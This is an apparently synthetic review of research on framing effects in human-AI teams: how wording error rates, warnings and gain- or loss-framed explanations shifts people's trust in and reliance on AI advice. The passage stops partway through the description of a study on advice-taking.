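# Framing effects in human-AI teams: how the wording of explanations changes human decisions and trust in AI advice

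## What is a framing effect, and how is it measured in decisions made with AI?

A framing effect is a change in a person's judgement or choice caused by how information is presented, while the facts stay the same. Psychologists first studied these effects with written questions about money, medicine and public policy. Researchers now also study them in decisions people make with help from artificial intelligence (AI). For example, a radiologist may read a scan with a program's verdict beside it, or a university officer may use predictions of who will drop out to decide which students need support. The program gives a recommendation (the answer or action it proposes) and often an explanation (the reasons, evidence or statement of certainty that go with it), but the person makes the final decision.

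Any recommendation or explanation can be worded in more than one way. In *The Psychology of Framing*, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) call framing unavoidable because every message has to take one particular form. An engineer words a warning screen once, but a large language model (LLM), a text-trained AI system that can write advice in ordinary language, produces new wording for each user. The framing can therefore differ between pieces of advice without anyone having decided that it should.

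### The disease problem and three types of framing

The best-known demonstration comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981). In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, they asked university students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between two programmes. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option.

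Another group, of 155 students, read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain option and 78% took the gamble, even though saving 200 people out of 600 is the same outcome as losing 400. Tversky and Kahneman saw the reversal among university faculty and physicians too, and in related problems the inconsistencies persisted when they paid participants real money.

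Researchers then tried so many variations that the findings began to look contradictory. Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998), in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, argued that the studies had used different definitions of framing and so had tapped different mental processes. They proposed three types:

- Risky choice framing, as in the disease problem, describes the outcomes of a sure option and a gamble as gains or as losses, and it affects how willing people are to take a risk.
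- Attribute framing describes one feature of one thing in positive or negative terms, and it affects how people rate that thing. Shoppers think better of ground beef with the label "75% lean" than of the same beef with the label "25% fat".
- Goal framing affects how persuasive a message is. The message urges some action by stressing either what people gain if they act or what they lose if they do not.

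All three kinds of framing can occur in advice from an AI. A hospital planning tool might describe its options by lives saved or by lives lost. A developer might introduce a model as "80% correct" or as "20% wrong", which is attribute framing. An example of goal framing is telling users either that checking the model's answers will catch mistakes or that failing to check will let mistakes through.

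### Equivalent wordings and selected facts

The two versions of the disease problem are logically equivalent. Much of what people call framing does not meet that standard, and the difference matters for what an experiment can prove. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) separates the two cases. Equivalence framing states one fact in two logically interchangeable ways, such as saying that two-thirds of voters support a policy or that one-third oppose it. A change of scale, such as giving a rate per day or per year, also counts. Emphasis framing stresses different aspects of an issue, which may all be true but are not equivalent. For example, a politician talking about homelessness can stress children's right to safe housing or the cost of emergency shelters.

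Most experiments on the wording of AI explanations use emphasis framing, because nobody can list every consideration behind a prediction and any explanation has to leave some out. Suppose a lending tool advises against a loan. One explanation mentions two missed payments, and another also mentions ten years of steady employment. The applicant's file is the same in both cases, but the loan officer who reads the longer explanation has learned something that the other officer has not. If the two officers decide differently, they may simply be responding to different evidence.

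Emphasis framing is similarly common in neighbouring fields. Brugman reports a review in which about nine in ten frames in experiments on political communication were emphasis frames. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar see this as a problem, arguing in *The End of Framing as We Know It* (2016) that framing now overlaps so much with priming, agenda-setting and persuasion that the concept explains very little. Brugman counters that politicians and journalists seldom limit themselves to equivalent wordings, so experiments on emphasis are closer to real communication. The same applies to AI advice. Experiments with equivalent wordings better isolate the effect of words, while experiments with selected facts are closer to what deployed systems show users. Researchers who vary the facts need to know the right answer to each case, because otherwise they can't tell whether the extra facts informed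 people or misled them.

### Why wording moves people

Tversky and Kahneman explained their results with prospect theory, their model of how people choose under risk. In this model, people value gains and losses from a reference point rather than final outcomes, and the wording of a problem can move that point. "200 people will be saved" can lead readers to start from 600 deaths and count the people saved as gains, while "400 people will die" can lead them to start from no deaths and count the deaths as losses.

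Two further features of the model produce the reversal. First, each additional gain or loss matters less as the total grows. Saving 200 people therefore feels worth more than a third of saving 600, so people choose the sure option. But the certain death of 400 people feels more than two-thirds as bad as the death of 600, so people choose the gamble when the outcomes are described as deaths. Second, people give moderate and high probabilities less weight than they should, which makes a sure gain more attractive and a sure loss more repellent.

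Loss aversion, a separate part of the theory, is the tendency to react more strongly to a loss than to a gain of the same size. It cannot produce the reversal in the disease problem by itself, though it is often given as the explanation. Someone who felt every loss exactly twice as strongly as the matching gain, and had no other bias, would be indifferent between the two programmes in both versions. Tversky and Kahneman use loss aversion to explain choices that involve no risk. For example, when shops wanted to pass on the cost of card payments, the credit-card industry asked for the price difference to be called a "cash discount" and not a "credit-card surcharge". The sums were identical, but customers are less willing to accept a surcharge, which feels like a loss, than to forgo a discount.

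A rival account starts from the fact that somebody chose the words. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, argue that two logically equivalent statements can still carry different information, because speakers do not pick between them at random. They call this information leakage. Suppose a speaker can use frame "A" or frame "B", and let C be some background condition that the listener cares about. If the speaker is more likely to use "A" when C holds than when it does not, then by Bayes' rule the listener should think C more probable after hearing "A" than after hearing "B":

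if P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C), then P(C | "A") > P(C | "B").

One of their experiments shows the regularity in how speakers describe results. Participants rolled a six-sided die with black and white faces six times and described the result. When black came up three times, 83% of participants reported the number of black rolls if the die had one black face, but only 36% did so if it had five. People tend to mention whatever is more plentiful than they expected. The wording therefore gives information about the die to a listener who starts out thinking the two dice equally likely. On hearing "black three times out of six", the listener should put the chance of the mostly white die at 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36), or about 70%. On hearing the logically equivalent "white three times out of six", the listener should put it at about 21%.

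Listeners seem to pick up such cues. Sher and McKenzie gave people one full and one empty glass and asked them to pour water from one to the other, then set down "a half-empty cup" or "a half-full cup". People more often chose the glass that had started full when asked for a half-empty one, and most had no idea what the experiment was about. In another study, participants described a research team to a supervisor. They were much more likely to quote a success rate for a brilliant team and a failure rate for a hopeless one, although both teams had the same record. A positive frame is therefore an implicit recommendation, and a listener who rates the thing more highly because of it has not made a mistake.

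These experiments show that frames carry information and that listeners notice it, but not that this inference causes the framing effect. *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects* (Leong, McKenzie and colleagues, 2017) tested that link with 414 students. Some students rated a basketball recruit who "made 40% of his shots" or "missed 60% of his shots", and gave average ratings of 4.93 and 3.42 out of 10. Others read the same sentences but estimated what share of shots a typical player makes. Those who read "missed" estimated 49%, against 42% among those who read "made". The researchers then passed each estimate to a new student, who saw the recruit's record in both wordings at once. Although these new students saw no one-sided frame, those given estimates from the "made" group rated the recruit 5.50, against 4.46 for those given estimates from the "missed" group. This difference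 was about half the size of the ordinary framing effect (a standardised effect of 0.40 against 0.81), though the two effects did not differ significantly.

If framing effects come from inference, people who already know what is typical should be harder to frame. Leong and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with 364 people, using a quiz to measure knowledge of professional basketball. The fitted difference between the "made" and "missed" ratings was 2.27 points among people with no correct answers and 0.56 among those with a perfect score. The basketball experts were as affected as anyone else by a frame about survival and death rates in a medical treatment. However, self-reported knowledge had made no difference in the first experiment, where few of the students knew much about the game.

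It is unclear how far leakage explains the framing effect in the disease problem. Sher and McKenzie asked people to describe the two programmes to a committee, choosing their own wording. Of those who preferred the sure option, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. This suggests that people's wording can reveal their preference. But participants mostly described the gamble in mixed terms, which the original problem does not use, and Sher and McKenzie say they do not know how important leakage is in that problem.

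Prospect theory and the leakage account make different predictions about advice from an AI. In prospect theory, the speaker does not matter. A stated error rate should weigh on people as a loss whoever wrote the sentence, and knowing typical error rates should give experts no special protection. On the leakage account, a doctor who reads that a tool is "wrong in 20% of cases" may infer that such tools usually do better, or that its makers are worried about the error rate. The framing effect should then be smaller among doctors who know how such tools usually perform, and it should vanish among people who believe the wording was chosen by a coin toss, because the choice would tell them nothing about the tool. Most framing experiments do assign the wording more or less at random, but the participants do not know this, so they may reasonably draw inferences from a choice that carries no information.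 Whether an AI or its developer manipulates people by exploiting this habit depends on the definition of manipulation, which is disputed.

### Trust, reliance and deserving to be trusted

Experimenters testing the effect of a wording can measure trust or reliance. Trust is an attitude towards the AI, usually measured with a questionnaire. Reliance is what a person does with the advice. A person can have one without the other. For example, a clerk may distrust a system but follow its advice because there is no time to do anything else.

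Trust and reliance do not measure the quality of an AI system. A system is trustworthy if it deserves trust, but a developer can make people trust it more by rewriting its messages without making it more accurate. For decisions, it matters how well people's trust and reliance match the system's quality. Appropriate reliance means following the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. People overrely when they follow wrong advice and underrely when they reject correct advice.

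Studies measure reliance in several ways, including the agreement rate, which is the share of cases in which the person's final answer matches the AI's. The switch rate is the share in which the person abandons an earlier answer for the AI's, and researchers often count only cases where the two had disagreed. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments, each with at least one behavioural measure of appropriate reliance. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, thirteen reported overreliance and only eight reported underreliance. Eight used agreement rates and eight used switch rates, but the reviewers stress that neither rate shows whether people were right to agree or switch. Twenty of the 22 experiments recruited lay people or online crowd workers, so most of this evidence comes from people with little training in the task and little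 at stake.

### One step or two

It also matters when participants see the AI's advice. In a one-step design, they see the case and the advice together and then answer. In a two-step design, they first answer alone, then see the advice and can change their answer. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis used two or more steps, because the newer measures require the participant's initial answer.

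With that first answer in hand, a researcher can sort the cases in which the person and the AI disagree. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists four outcomes for a task with a right and a wrong answer:

| First answer | AI's advice | What the person does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps own answer | Incorrect self-reliance |
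| Right | Wrong | Keeps own answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches | Overreliance |

Two scores summarise the table. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and correct AI advice in which the person corrected the answer. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a correct first answer and wrong AI advice in which the person kept the answer. Both scores exclude cases where the first answer matched the advice, because there is no way to tell whether the advice had any influence. A one-step study cannot exclude these cases, so it counts a person who agrees with wrong advice as overreliant even if that person would have made the same mistake alone.

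The two-step design may change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Earlier researchers hoped it would improve decisions by making people think before they saw the advice, and one experiment found less overreliance with two steps than with an ordinary explanation. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) compared one-step and two-step designs in *Not All Trust is the Same*. Their 298 participants played staff in a student support office and judged whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. They received advice that appeared to come from an AI, but the researchers had fixed the answers in advance, with four of the 15 wrong. About half of the participants worked in one step and half in two, and about half of each group also saw an explanation highlighting the three features of the student's record that best fitted the prediction.

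The two-step design increased overreliance, multiplying the odds of accepting a wrong recommendation by about 1.6. The researchers suggest that people who had already put effort into an answer were more open to the AI's recommendation afterwards. The result may not apply to professional work, because the stakes were imaginary and participants got no feedback on their answers during the task. However, it does contradict the idea that answering first automatically protects people from overreliance.

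The same experiment shows why reported trust and behaviour need to be measured separately. Participants filled in a standard trust questionnaire afterwards, and their scores correlated at only r = 0.25 with both their agreement rates and their switch rates. Differences in reported trust therefore accounted for about 6% of the differences in agreement. Agreement and switching correlated with each other at 0.70.

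Some factors had a detectable effect only on reported trust or only on behavior. Participants who saw explanations reported higher trust in the two-step groups and slightly lower trust in the one-step groups, but Spillner and colleagues found no reliable effect of explanations on behavior. Participants who felt they knew little about the subject reported less trust but followed the AI just as often. The two-step design increased overreliance but had no general effect on reported trust. An experiment on wording that relied only on a questionnaire could therefore miss a change in decisions, or find an increase in trust that did not affect decisions.

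Agreement is also ambiguous, because a participant whose own hunches resemble the AI's will often agree with it while ignoring its advice. Random assignment partly solves this problem in a framing experiment, since groups that read different wordings should have similar hunches on average. A difference in agreement between the groups is then an effect of the wording, even in a one-step design. However, researchers cannot tell from a one-step design which participants changed their minds.

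### When more agreement means better decisions

Suppose a new wording does raise agreement. Whether decisions improve depends on how good the advice is, and for a task with two possible answers the relation is simple. Let p be the AI's accuracy, r the rate at which people agree with it when it is right, and w the rate at which they agree when it is wrong. The final answer is correct when the AI is right and the person agrees, which happens in a share p·r of all cases. It is also correct when the AI is wrong and the person disagrees, because rejecting the wrong one of two answers leaves the right one. So

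team accuracy = p·r + (1 − p)(1 − w).

If an AI is right 80% of the time, and people agree with 80% of its right advice and 50% of its wrong advice, team accuracy is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 74%. If more appealing wording raises both rates of agreement by ten points, to 90% and 60%, accuracy rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 80%. With an AI that is right only half the time, the same wording leaves accuracy at 65%, although people agree with the AI ten points more often. In general, adding d to both rates changes accuracy by d(2p − 1), where p is the AI's accuracy, so the appealing wording lowers team accuracy when the AI is right less than half the time.

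Even the rise in accuracy from 74% to 80% does not show better judgement. People were 30 percentage points more likely to accept right advice than wrong advice both before and after the change. They only deferred more to a system that is usually right, and the AI alone would also have scored 80%. A different wording might leave r at 80% and lower w from 50% to 20%. The team's accuracy would also rise to 80%, but overall agreement with the AI would fall from 74% to 68%. With the weaker AI, this wording would raise accuracy from 65% to 80%.

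The starting values in this example are close to how people behaved in the experiment by Spillner and colleagues. The AI was right in 73% of cases, participants agreed with it 73% of the time, and their final accuracy was also 73%. Under the formula, these figures imply that participants accepted roughly 82% of the right advice and about half of the wrong advice.

People can agree with an AI at the same rate and still reach very different accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. They score 100% if they overrule it exactly when it is wrong, but only 33.3% if they overrule it only when it is right. With three or more options, a person who rejects a wrong answer can still pick another wrong one, so the 1 − w in the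 formula overstates the benefit of rejecting wrong advice.

The usual terms, overreliance and underreliance, can also mislead. For example, people who accept 90% of an 80%-accurate AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong, would score 74%. That is worse than the AI alone, so they seem to rely on it too little, but most of their errors come from accepting wrong advice, so they also seem to rely on it too much. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, trace this contradiction to a definition that mixes up two failings. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person goes with the AI when the two disagree, and they compare it with the level that an ideally rational person would choose given the same information. If that information doesn't help to tell good advice from bad, and the AI is more accurate than the person, the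 ideal person always follows the AI. By this standard, the people in the example rely on it too little.

Guo and colleagues then divide the shortfall from ideal performance into two parts. Reliance loss is the part caused by following the AI too often or too seldom overall. Discrimination loss is the part caused by following it in the wrong cases, given how often people follow it overall. Wording that makes all advice more attractive mainly affects reliance loss, and whether it helps depends on whether people were following the AI too little to begin with. To reduce discrimination loss, an explanation has to help people recognise when the AI is wrong.

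## Do people rely less on an AI when told how often it errs?

Telling people how often an AI errs is a simple way to prepare them for its mistakes. With attribute framing, the developer of a diagnostic tool can describe the same accuracy as "80% correct" or "20% wrong". If the mention of error makes doctors check the tool's advice more carefully, they should reject more of its wrong advice and still accept the right advice. But if it only makes them think less of the tool, they may reject more of its advice, whether right or wrong.

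### "20% wrong" against "80% correct"

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) compared the two descriptions in an experiment with 175 university students. The students imagined they were clinicians checking tissue samples for a rare, fictitious disease. Each sample contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended only on which colour was more common. Some students learned that a dark majority meant disease, and others learned that a light majority did.

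Before the task, 64 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, 52 read that 80% were correct, and 59 read no figure. All of them classified 60 samples with the AI's suggested diagnosis on the screen. The researchers had fixed the suggestions in advance to be wrong for all ten samples with 40% dark and 60% light cells, and right for the other 50. The true error rate was therefore 16.7%, which the researchers rounded to 20% in the message.

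Next, the students classified another 25 samples without the AI. Five had the same 40/60 mix, so students who had picked up the AI's bias would keep getting them wrong. Another five had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so there was no right answer and students might decide according to the AI's bias.

The table shows how often each group misclassified the 40/60 samples and how often, at the end, they thought the AI had been wrong.

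| Description of the AI | Errors with the AI on | Errors with the AI off | Estimate of the AI's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 27% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 13% | 35% |
| No figure | 29% | 19% | 22% |

The errors fall in the order Vicente and Matute expected. But their tests do not establish the conclusion in their abstract that stressing the risk of error, more than stressing accuracy, made students less likely to follow wrong suggestions and to acquire the AI's bias. They divided the 40/60 samples into three blocks of five, two with the AI on and one with it off. The only significant difference between groups was in the second block, between "20% wrong" and no figure (p = 0.022). The two wordings did not differ significantly in any block (p = 0.997 in the second).

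One wording may still work better than the other, because an experiment of this size could easily miss a useful effect. With the AI on, the gap between them was seven points in favour of "20% wrong". A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations gives a 95% confidence interval from 5 points in favour of "80% correct" to 19 points in favour of "20% wrong".

The one significant contrast was between students who read "20% wrong" and students who were given no figure. Because the first group had extra information, this is not a framing effect either, and it may only show that people are more careful when they know about errors. Students who had learned that a dark majority meant disease also unexpectedly made more errors than the others. When the researchers included which rule each student had learned in the analysis, the overall difference between the three groups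 was no longer significant, with the AI on (p = 0.068) or off (p = 0.129).

The evidence that the wording protected students from the AI's bias is even weaker. With the AI off, the three groups' error rates did not differ significantly. On the evenly split samples, students' answers matched the AI's earlier bias 45% of the time if they had been told "20% wrong", 46% if told "80% correct" and 54% if given no figure. These rates did not differ significantly either, and all are close to chance.

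Students did not seem to reject good advice after seeing either figure. When the AI was right, all three groups made very few errors. However, the task was so easy that people working alone in an earlier study by the same researchers had error rates of 6% or less. Students could therefore have reached the same correct answers without using the AI's advice. In a harder task, where people need the advice, a stated error rate might also make them reject correct recommendations, and this experiment could not have detected that effect.

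The students who had read "80% correct" gave the highest estimates of the AI's error rate. This is puzzling, because if the words "20% wrong" worked by making the AI seem worse, the students who read them should have given the highest estimates. Some of the "80% correct" group may have confused accuracy with error on the answer scale. If a quarter of them had entered 80% and the rest 20%, their average would have been exactly 35%. The students also gave their estimates after the task, so the estimates do not show what the wording led them to expect at the start, when any information leakage from the choice of words would have mattered most.

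The students who were not told an error rate estimated it most accurately, yet they accepted the most wrong advice. They had noticed roughly how often the AI failed but had not learned to reject its wrong suggestions. People cannot use a single error rate, given at the start, to identify which recommendations are wrong. Statements of uncertainty attached to individual answers might help them do so.

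### Any figure against no figure

Lacson and colleagues (2005) asked people to find a target letter among other letters with the help of an automated aid described as either "80% correct" or "20% incorrect". Vicente and Matute cite this study as evidence that the two wordings led people to use the aid differently, but they do not say which wording led to more use.

People who were told nothing about an AI's performance accepted its suggestions more, and found them more reasonable, than people who were told its accuracy or error rate (Kim and Song, 2020). Vicente and Matute report that the same researchers later found a similar pattern for trust when people chose items for surviving in a desert, and that in both studies it made no difference whether the figure was "80% accuracy" or a "20% error rate".

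In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025) describe the 2020 study differently, reporting that people accepted more suggestions after the positive wording than after the negative one. Kim and Song's own abstract mentions only the effect of giving a figure at all. Hunsicker and colleagues also cite a 2019 experiment by Septiari and Goedono, in which people were more likely to accept a decision aid's recommendations after reading that it was correct in 8 out of 10 cases than after reading that it was incorrect in 2 out of 10. The evidence on the two wordings is therefore mixed.

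Giving any accuracy figure may lower reliance because the figure falls short of what people expect. Hunsicker and colleagues cite earlier research in which people expected automated systems to work almost perfectly, and someone with that expectation would find 80% accuracy disappointing in either wording. The results of Vicente and Matute's experiment loosely fit this explanation, since both groups of students given a figure made fewer errors than the group given none, although the difference for "80% correct" was not significant. Kim and Song measured acceptance, which does not show whether the people who accepted fewer suggestions made better decisions.

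In an experiment, Hunsicker and colleagues asked 468 people recruited online to imagine choosing an AI system for an organisation. Each participant picked one of three systems for use in medicine, hiring, lending or criminal justice. The most accurate system was right in 95% of cases but gave no insight into its decisions, the most transparent was right in 75%, and the third was in between. Half of the participants saw these figures as accuracy rates and half as error rates, and everyone also saw them as counts out of 100 cases.

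Participants who saw accuracy rates rated the system they had picked 0.17 points higher for competence and 0.18 points higher for trust, on five-point scales, than those who saw error rates. But the wording had no reliable effect on which system they picked. The researchers had expected error rates to push people towards the most accurate system. The estimate leaned that way, but it was too imprecise to rule out no effect or a small one in the opposite direction (p = 0.226). Participants compared three systems side by side, all described with the same wording, so making every system look slightly worse gave them little reason to choose differently, but a doctor with a single tool has no other system to compare it with.

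### General warnings

Developers often warn users that an AI can be wrong but don't say how often. Vicente and Matute tested such a warning in two further experiments with the same tissue task. In the first, 198 people recruited online read that AI recommendations can help reduce human error. About half of them also read that AI systems are not infallible and can be biased. On the samples where the AI gave wrong advice, warned participants made errors about 17% of the time and unwarned participants about 30%. With the AI off, the rates were about 14% and 28%. The difference between the groups was significant overall (p = 0.005), which makes this the paper's clearest result in favour of warnings.

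It did not hold up well when the researchers repeated the test with 243 new participants, including a group who worked without the AI throughout. While the AI was on, the warning made almost no difference:

| Group | Errors with the AI on | Errors with the AI off |
|---|---|---|
| AI with warning | 32% | 15% |
| AI without warning | 35% | 24% |
| No AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute still conclude that the warning reduced the bias people carried over once the AI was off, because unwarned participants then made significantly more errors than people who had never had the AI, while warned participants did not. That argument is indirect, and the direct comparison between warned and unwarned participants (15% and 24%) was not significant. The experiment shows more clearly that people did much better on these samples without the AI than with it, whether or not they had read a warning.

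Warnings can also make people doubt a system that works well. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Gaba and colleagues (2024) in which an explicit warning about bias made people less likely to trust a model that was fair. *Reliability Matters* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar problem in judgements about news. Across three experiments, 2,692 online workers rated the accuracy of 24 stories about COVID-19, half of them fake. Every fake story had a label showing that an AI system disputed it, and no real story did, so the labels were always right.

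In the third experiment, 968 people were told before one half of the stories that the AI was "pretty unreliable" and would probably make many mistakes, and before the other half that it was "pretty reliable". On a seven-point scale, they rated real stories 5.35 on average after the warning and 5.68 after the reliable description, while their ratings of fake stories barely differed, at 2.16 and 2.14. After the warning, participants seem to have suspected the AI of missing fake stories, so they doubted true ones that had no label. The warning therefore made them slightly worse at telling real stories from fake ones. Since the AI made no mistakes, this was underreliance. The warning also lowered trust in the AI from 5.21 to 4.52 out of seven.

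Seo and colleagues also tested the wording of explanations. Below the label on each fake story, some participants saw a bar chart with the AI's scores for the story's content, source and user comments. In the first experiment, the bars ran from "less credible" to "more credible". Participants who saw these charts gave real stories lower ratings than participants who saw only the labels. The charts had no significant effect on ratings of the fake stories.

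The second experiment added a version with red bars running from "less false" to "more false". With these charts, fake stories got an average rating of 2.89, compared with 3.22 with the "credible" charts and 3.17 with the label alone. The researchers used the same set of mostly low scores for both kinds of chart, so the scores made stories look less credible on the "credible" charts but less false on the "false" charts. People still believed the fake stories less when they saw the "false" charts, which suggests that the word "false" and the red colour influenced people more than the scores did.

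It is unclear whether the "false" charts improved judgement. Participants who saw them also rated real stories somewhat lower, though not significantly, and there was no reliable evidence that the charts affected fake stories more than real ones. The advantage of the "false" charts did not recur in the third experiment, where ratings of fake stories were already very low. In all three experiments, people trusted the AI most when they saw the label without a chart.

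### Detailed warnings and confidence

Chatbots such as ChatGPT carry a short, permanent disclaimer that AI can make mistakes. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more detailed warnings would help people who use LLMs for health questions. Of the 500 US participants, 116 saw only the usual disclaimer. The other 384 first went through a series of cards that each described one risk and illustrated it with a faulty health conversation. Some cards covered general risks of LLMs and others risks specific to health. Some participants also read why LLMs produce such problems. Everyone then viewed the same five chatbot conversations, on topics from diabetes to loneliness.

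The cards lowered trust in LLMs for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. Health-specific cards lowered it more than general ones, but explaining the causes of the risks had no reliable further effect. The researchers had also expected the cards to make people more confident about deciding when to rely on an LLM, but average confidence did not differ significantly (3.85 with the cards and 3.97 with the disclaimer alone).

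Zhou and colleagues describe the warnings as a way to correct excessive trust. One finding supports this. Among people who saw only the disclaimer, those who knew least about LLMs trusted them most, and the cards narrowed that gap. But the researchers did not measure how trustworthy the LLM's answers were, so lower trust was not necessarily more appropriate. They also did not measure reliance. Participants said how comfortable they would be using an LLM or a search engine for various tasks. The cards shifted their preference away from LLMs for medical questions and for help living with a condition, but not for emotional companionship, for which people preferred the LLM with or without the cards.

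Participants' comments suggest why confidence did not rise. Many wrote that they would be more careful or verify important information, but few wrote what they would check or how. The cards may have helped mainly people who already knew enough to act on them. In an exploratory analysis, participants who did well on a two-question test of AI knowledge were more confident with the cards than with the disclaimer alone, while those who liked analytical thinking less were less confident with the cards.

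## What happens when a choice or a recommendation is put as a gain or a loss?

An error rate describes the AI, but an explanation can also describe what people could gain by acting or lose by not acting, which is called goal framing. For example, a program that recommends an early scan can explain that scanning now gives doctors time to treat the patient, or that doctors could lose that time by waiting. Because of loss aversion, the second version would probably influence people more. A gain or loss frame can also come from outside the AI's message, such as from how an employer pays for a task or how a user words a question.

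### Gains and costs in the explanation

Cabitza (2027), in *How Explanation Framing Shapes Reliance on AI in Clinical Decision Support*, compared gain-oriented, cost-oriented and neutral explanations in an experiment with 52 obstetric nurses and 15 clinical cases. The cost-oriented explanations stressed, for example, the risks of not following the advice. Nurses diagnosed more accurately with gain-oriented or cost-oriented explanations than with neutral ones. The cost-oriented explanations greatly increased appropriate reliance, but they often also increased automation bias, the tendency to defer to an AI even when it is wrong.

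This combination looks contradictory, since appropriate reliance includes rejecting wrong advice. It can occur if the wording wins over people who would otherwise have rejected right advice, and if the AI is usually right. The earlier formula for team accuracy, where p is the AI's accuracy on a task with two possible answers, shows how. If a new wording adds a points to agreement with right advice and b points to agreement with wrong advice, then

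change in accuracy = p·a − (1 − p)·b.

With an AI that is right 80% of the time, a wording improves nurses' overall accuracy if it raises their acceptance rate for wrong recommendations by less than four times as much as for right ones. For example, a wording that persuades them to accept ten more of every 100 right recommendations could also lead them to accept almost 40 more of every 100 wrong ones, and their accuracy would still rise. The limit is lower for a less accurate AI, and Cabitza recommends strategic framing only where the AI is reliable. Even then, an accuracy score weights all errors equally, although some mistakes in obstetrics are much worse than others.

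Loss wording also misleads nurses when the AI's advice is bad, which is when they most need to resist it. The explanation warns of the risks of ignoring the advice, but the danger then lies in following it.

The advantage over neutral wording may not be a pure framing effect, because the neutral explanation leaves out the consequences that the others mention. This makes it emphasis framing. Gain and cost wording both helped, which would fit a simple account in which any mention of consequences makes nurses pay more attention. Comparing gain wording with cost wording is a better test of framing, although 52 nurses is a small group for it.

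A recommendation can also feel like a loss because of the action it calls for. Jenkin, Ovchinnikov and colleagues studied this in *Explanation Seeking and Anomalous Recommendation Adherence*, using an imaginary rental site similar to Airbnb. According to the Smith School of Business in *Explaining Away AI Insights*, 363 business students played hosts and learned that similar properties had rented at prices between $110 and $170. Each student set a price, received a recommendation from a human or an AI adviser, and could ask for an explanation before settling on a final price. The adviser told one group to lower their price and the other to raise it. Every recommendation would have increased the student's expected revenue.

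Students were significantly less likely to follow advice to lower their price, but this reluctance was weaker when the adviser was an AI. The researchers suggest that people consider an AI more competent than a human at tasks that depend on data. Explanations did little to help. Only about half of the students asked for one, they asked an AI less often than a human, and many who asked kept their original price.

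All the advice was good, so students who rejected it relied on it too little, and the AI adviser reduced that error. But the experiment included no bad advice, so it is unclear whether students would also have accepted a harmful price cut more readily from an AI. The two groups also received opposite recommendations, so this is not strictly a framing effect. Students had just learned that properties rent successfully for $110 to $170, which gave them a sensible reason to doubt that they needed to charge less. A stricter test would recommend the same price cut to everyone, describing it to some as less money per booking and to others as a better chance of getting a booking.

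### Tasks that pay by gains or by losses

Gain and loss frames can affect how people work with an AI that gives no advice in words. Gurney, Miller and Pynadath (2023), in *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices with an AI Teammate*, asked people recruited online to find the best setting for two dials, and analysed results from 397 of them. Each dial had 24 positions, and each of the 576 combinations had a hidden score. Participants tried a combination, saw its score, and could stop whenever they liked. Better final choices earned a larger bonus. Scores were positive in the gain frame, where participants tried to collect points, and negative in the loss frame, where they tried to lose as few points as possible.

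Each participant completed two rounds alone and then two with an AI helper that controlled one of the dials. The helper could not see the scores in advance and had to learn by trying combinations, as the participants did. The researchers divided each final score by the average score available in that round, because some rounds offered higher scores than others.

| Frame | Change in settings tried with the helper | Change in adjusted score |
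|---|---|---|
| Gain | 6 fewer | −0.029 (not significant) |
| Loss | 20 fewer | −0.186 (p < 0.001) |

The average adjusted score across all participants working alone was 3.72 for the two rounds together, so the loss group's scores fell by about 5%. Gurney and colleagues suggest that people in the loss frame trusted the helper too much.

One passage in their results points the other way, stating that loss-frame participants achieved significantly better scores than the others. This seems to be a mistake in the description. The quantity tested there is the score alone minus the score with the helper, so a higher value means a bigger fall. The reported difference of 0.156 also matches the gap between the two falls in the table. (The printed confidence interval, 0.185 to 0.294, does not contain 0.156, but the test statistic implies a lower limit of about 0.0185, so the authors probably misplaced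 a decimal point.)

Overreliance on the helper is a less certain explanation for the fall in scores. People in the loss frame had searched more than the others when working alone, so they had more effort to cut. The solo rounds always came first, and no group did all four rounds alone, so tiredness or practice could have contributed. Gurney and colleagues found that the number of submitted settings fell significantly only when the helper arrived, not between the two solo rounds or the two assisted ones, which makes tiredness a less likely explanation for the reduced search. However, participants also lost control of one dial when the helper arrived. And because the helper compared two combinations each time a participant submitted a setting, searching did not fall in proportion to submissions.

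Another result makes it harder to attribute the lower scores to reduced effort. Half of the participants could see the best possible score above the dials. They tried only 6 fewer settings with the helper, compared with 19 fewer among those who could not see it. Yet their scores fell significantly, by 0.121, while the other group's scores fell by 0.090, which was not significant. The helper never made a recommendation that people could accept or reject, so the experiment measured effort, not reliance on advice.

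Chang (2025), in *The impact of phrasing on advice-taking under gain and loss frames*, varied both the frame of the task and the wording of the advice. University students in China chose between a green and a blue card over 100 trials, and the more promising colour changed from time to time. Before each choice, they got a tip from an adviser, a computer program that was right 60% of the time. Chang did not present the adviser as an AI. Students knew only that it had more information than they did and was right more than half the time.

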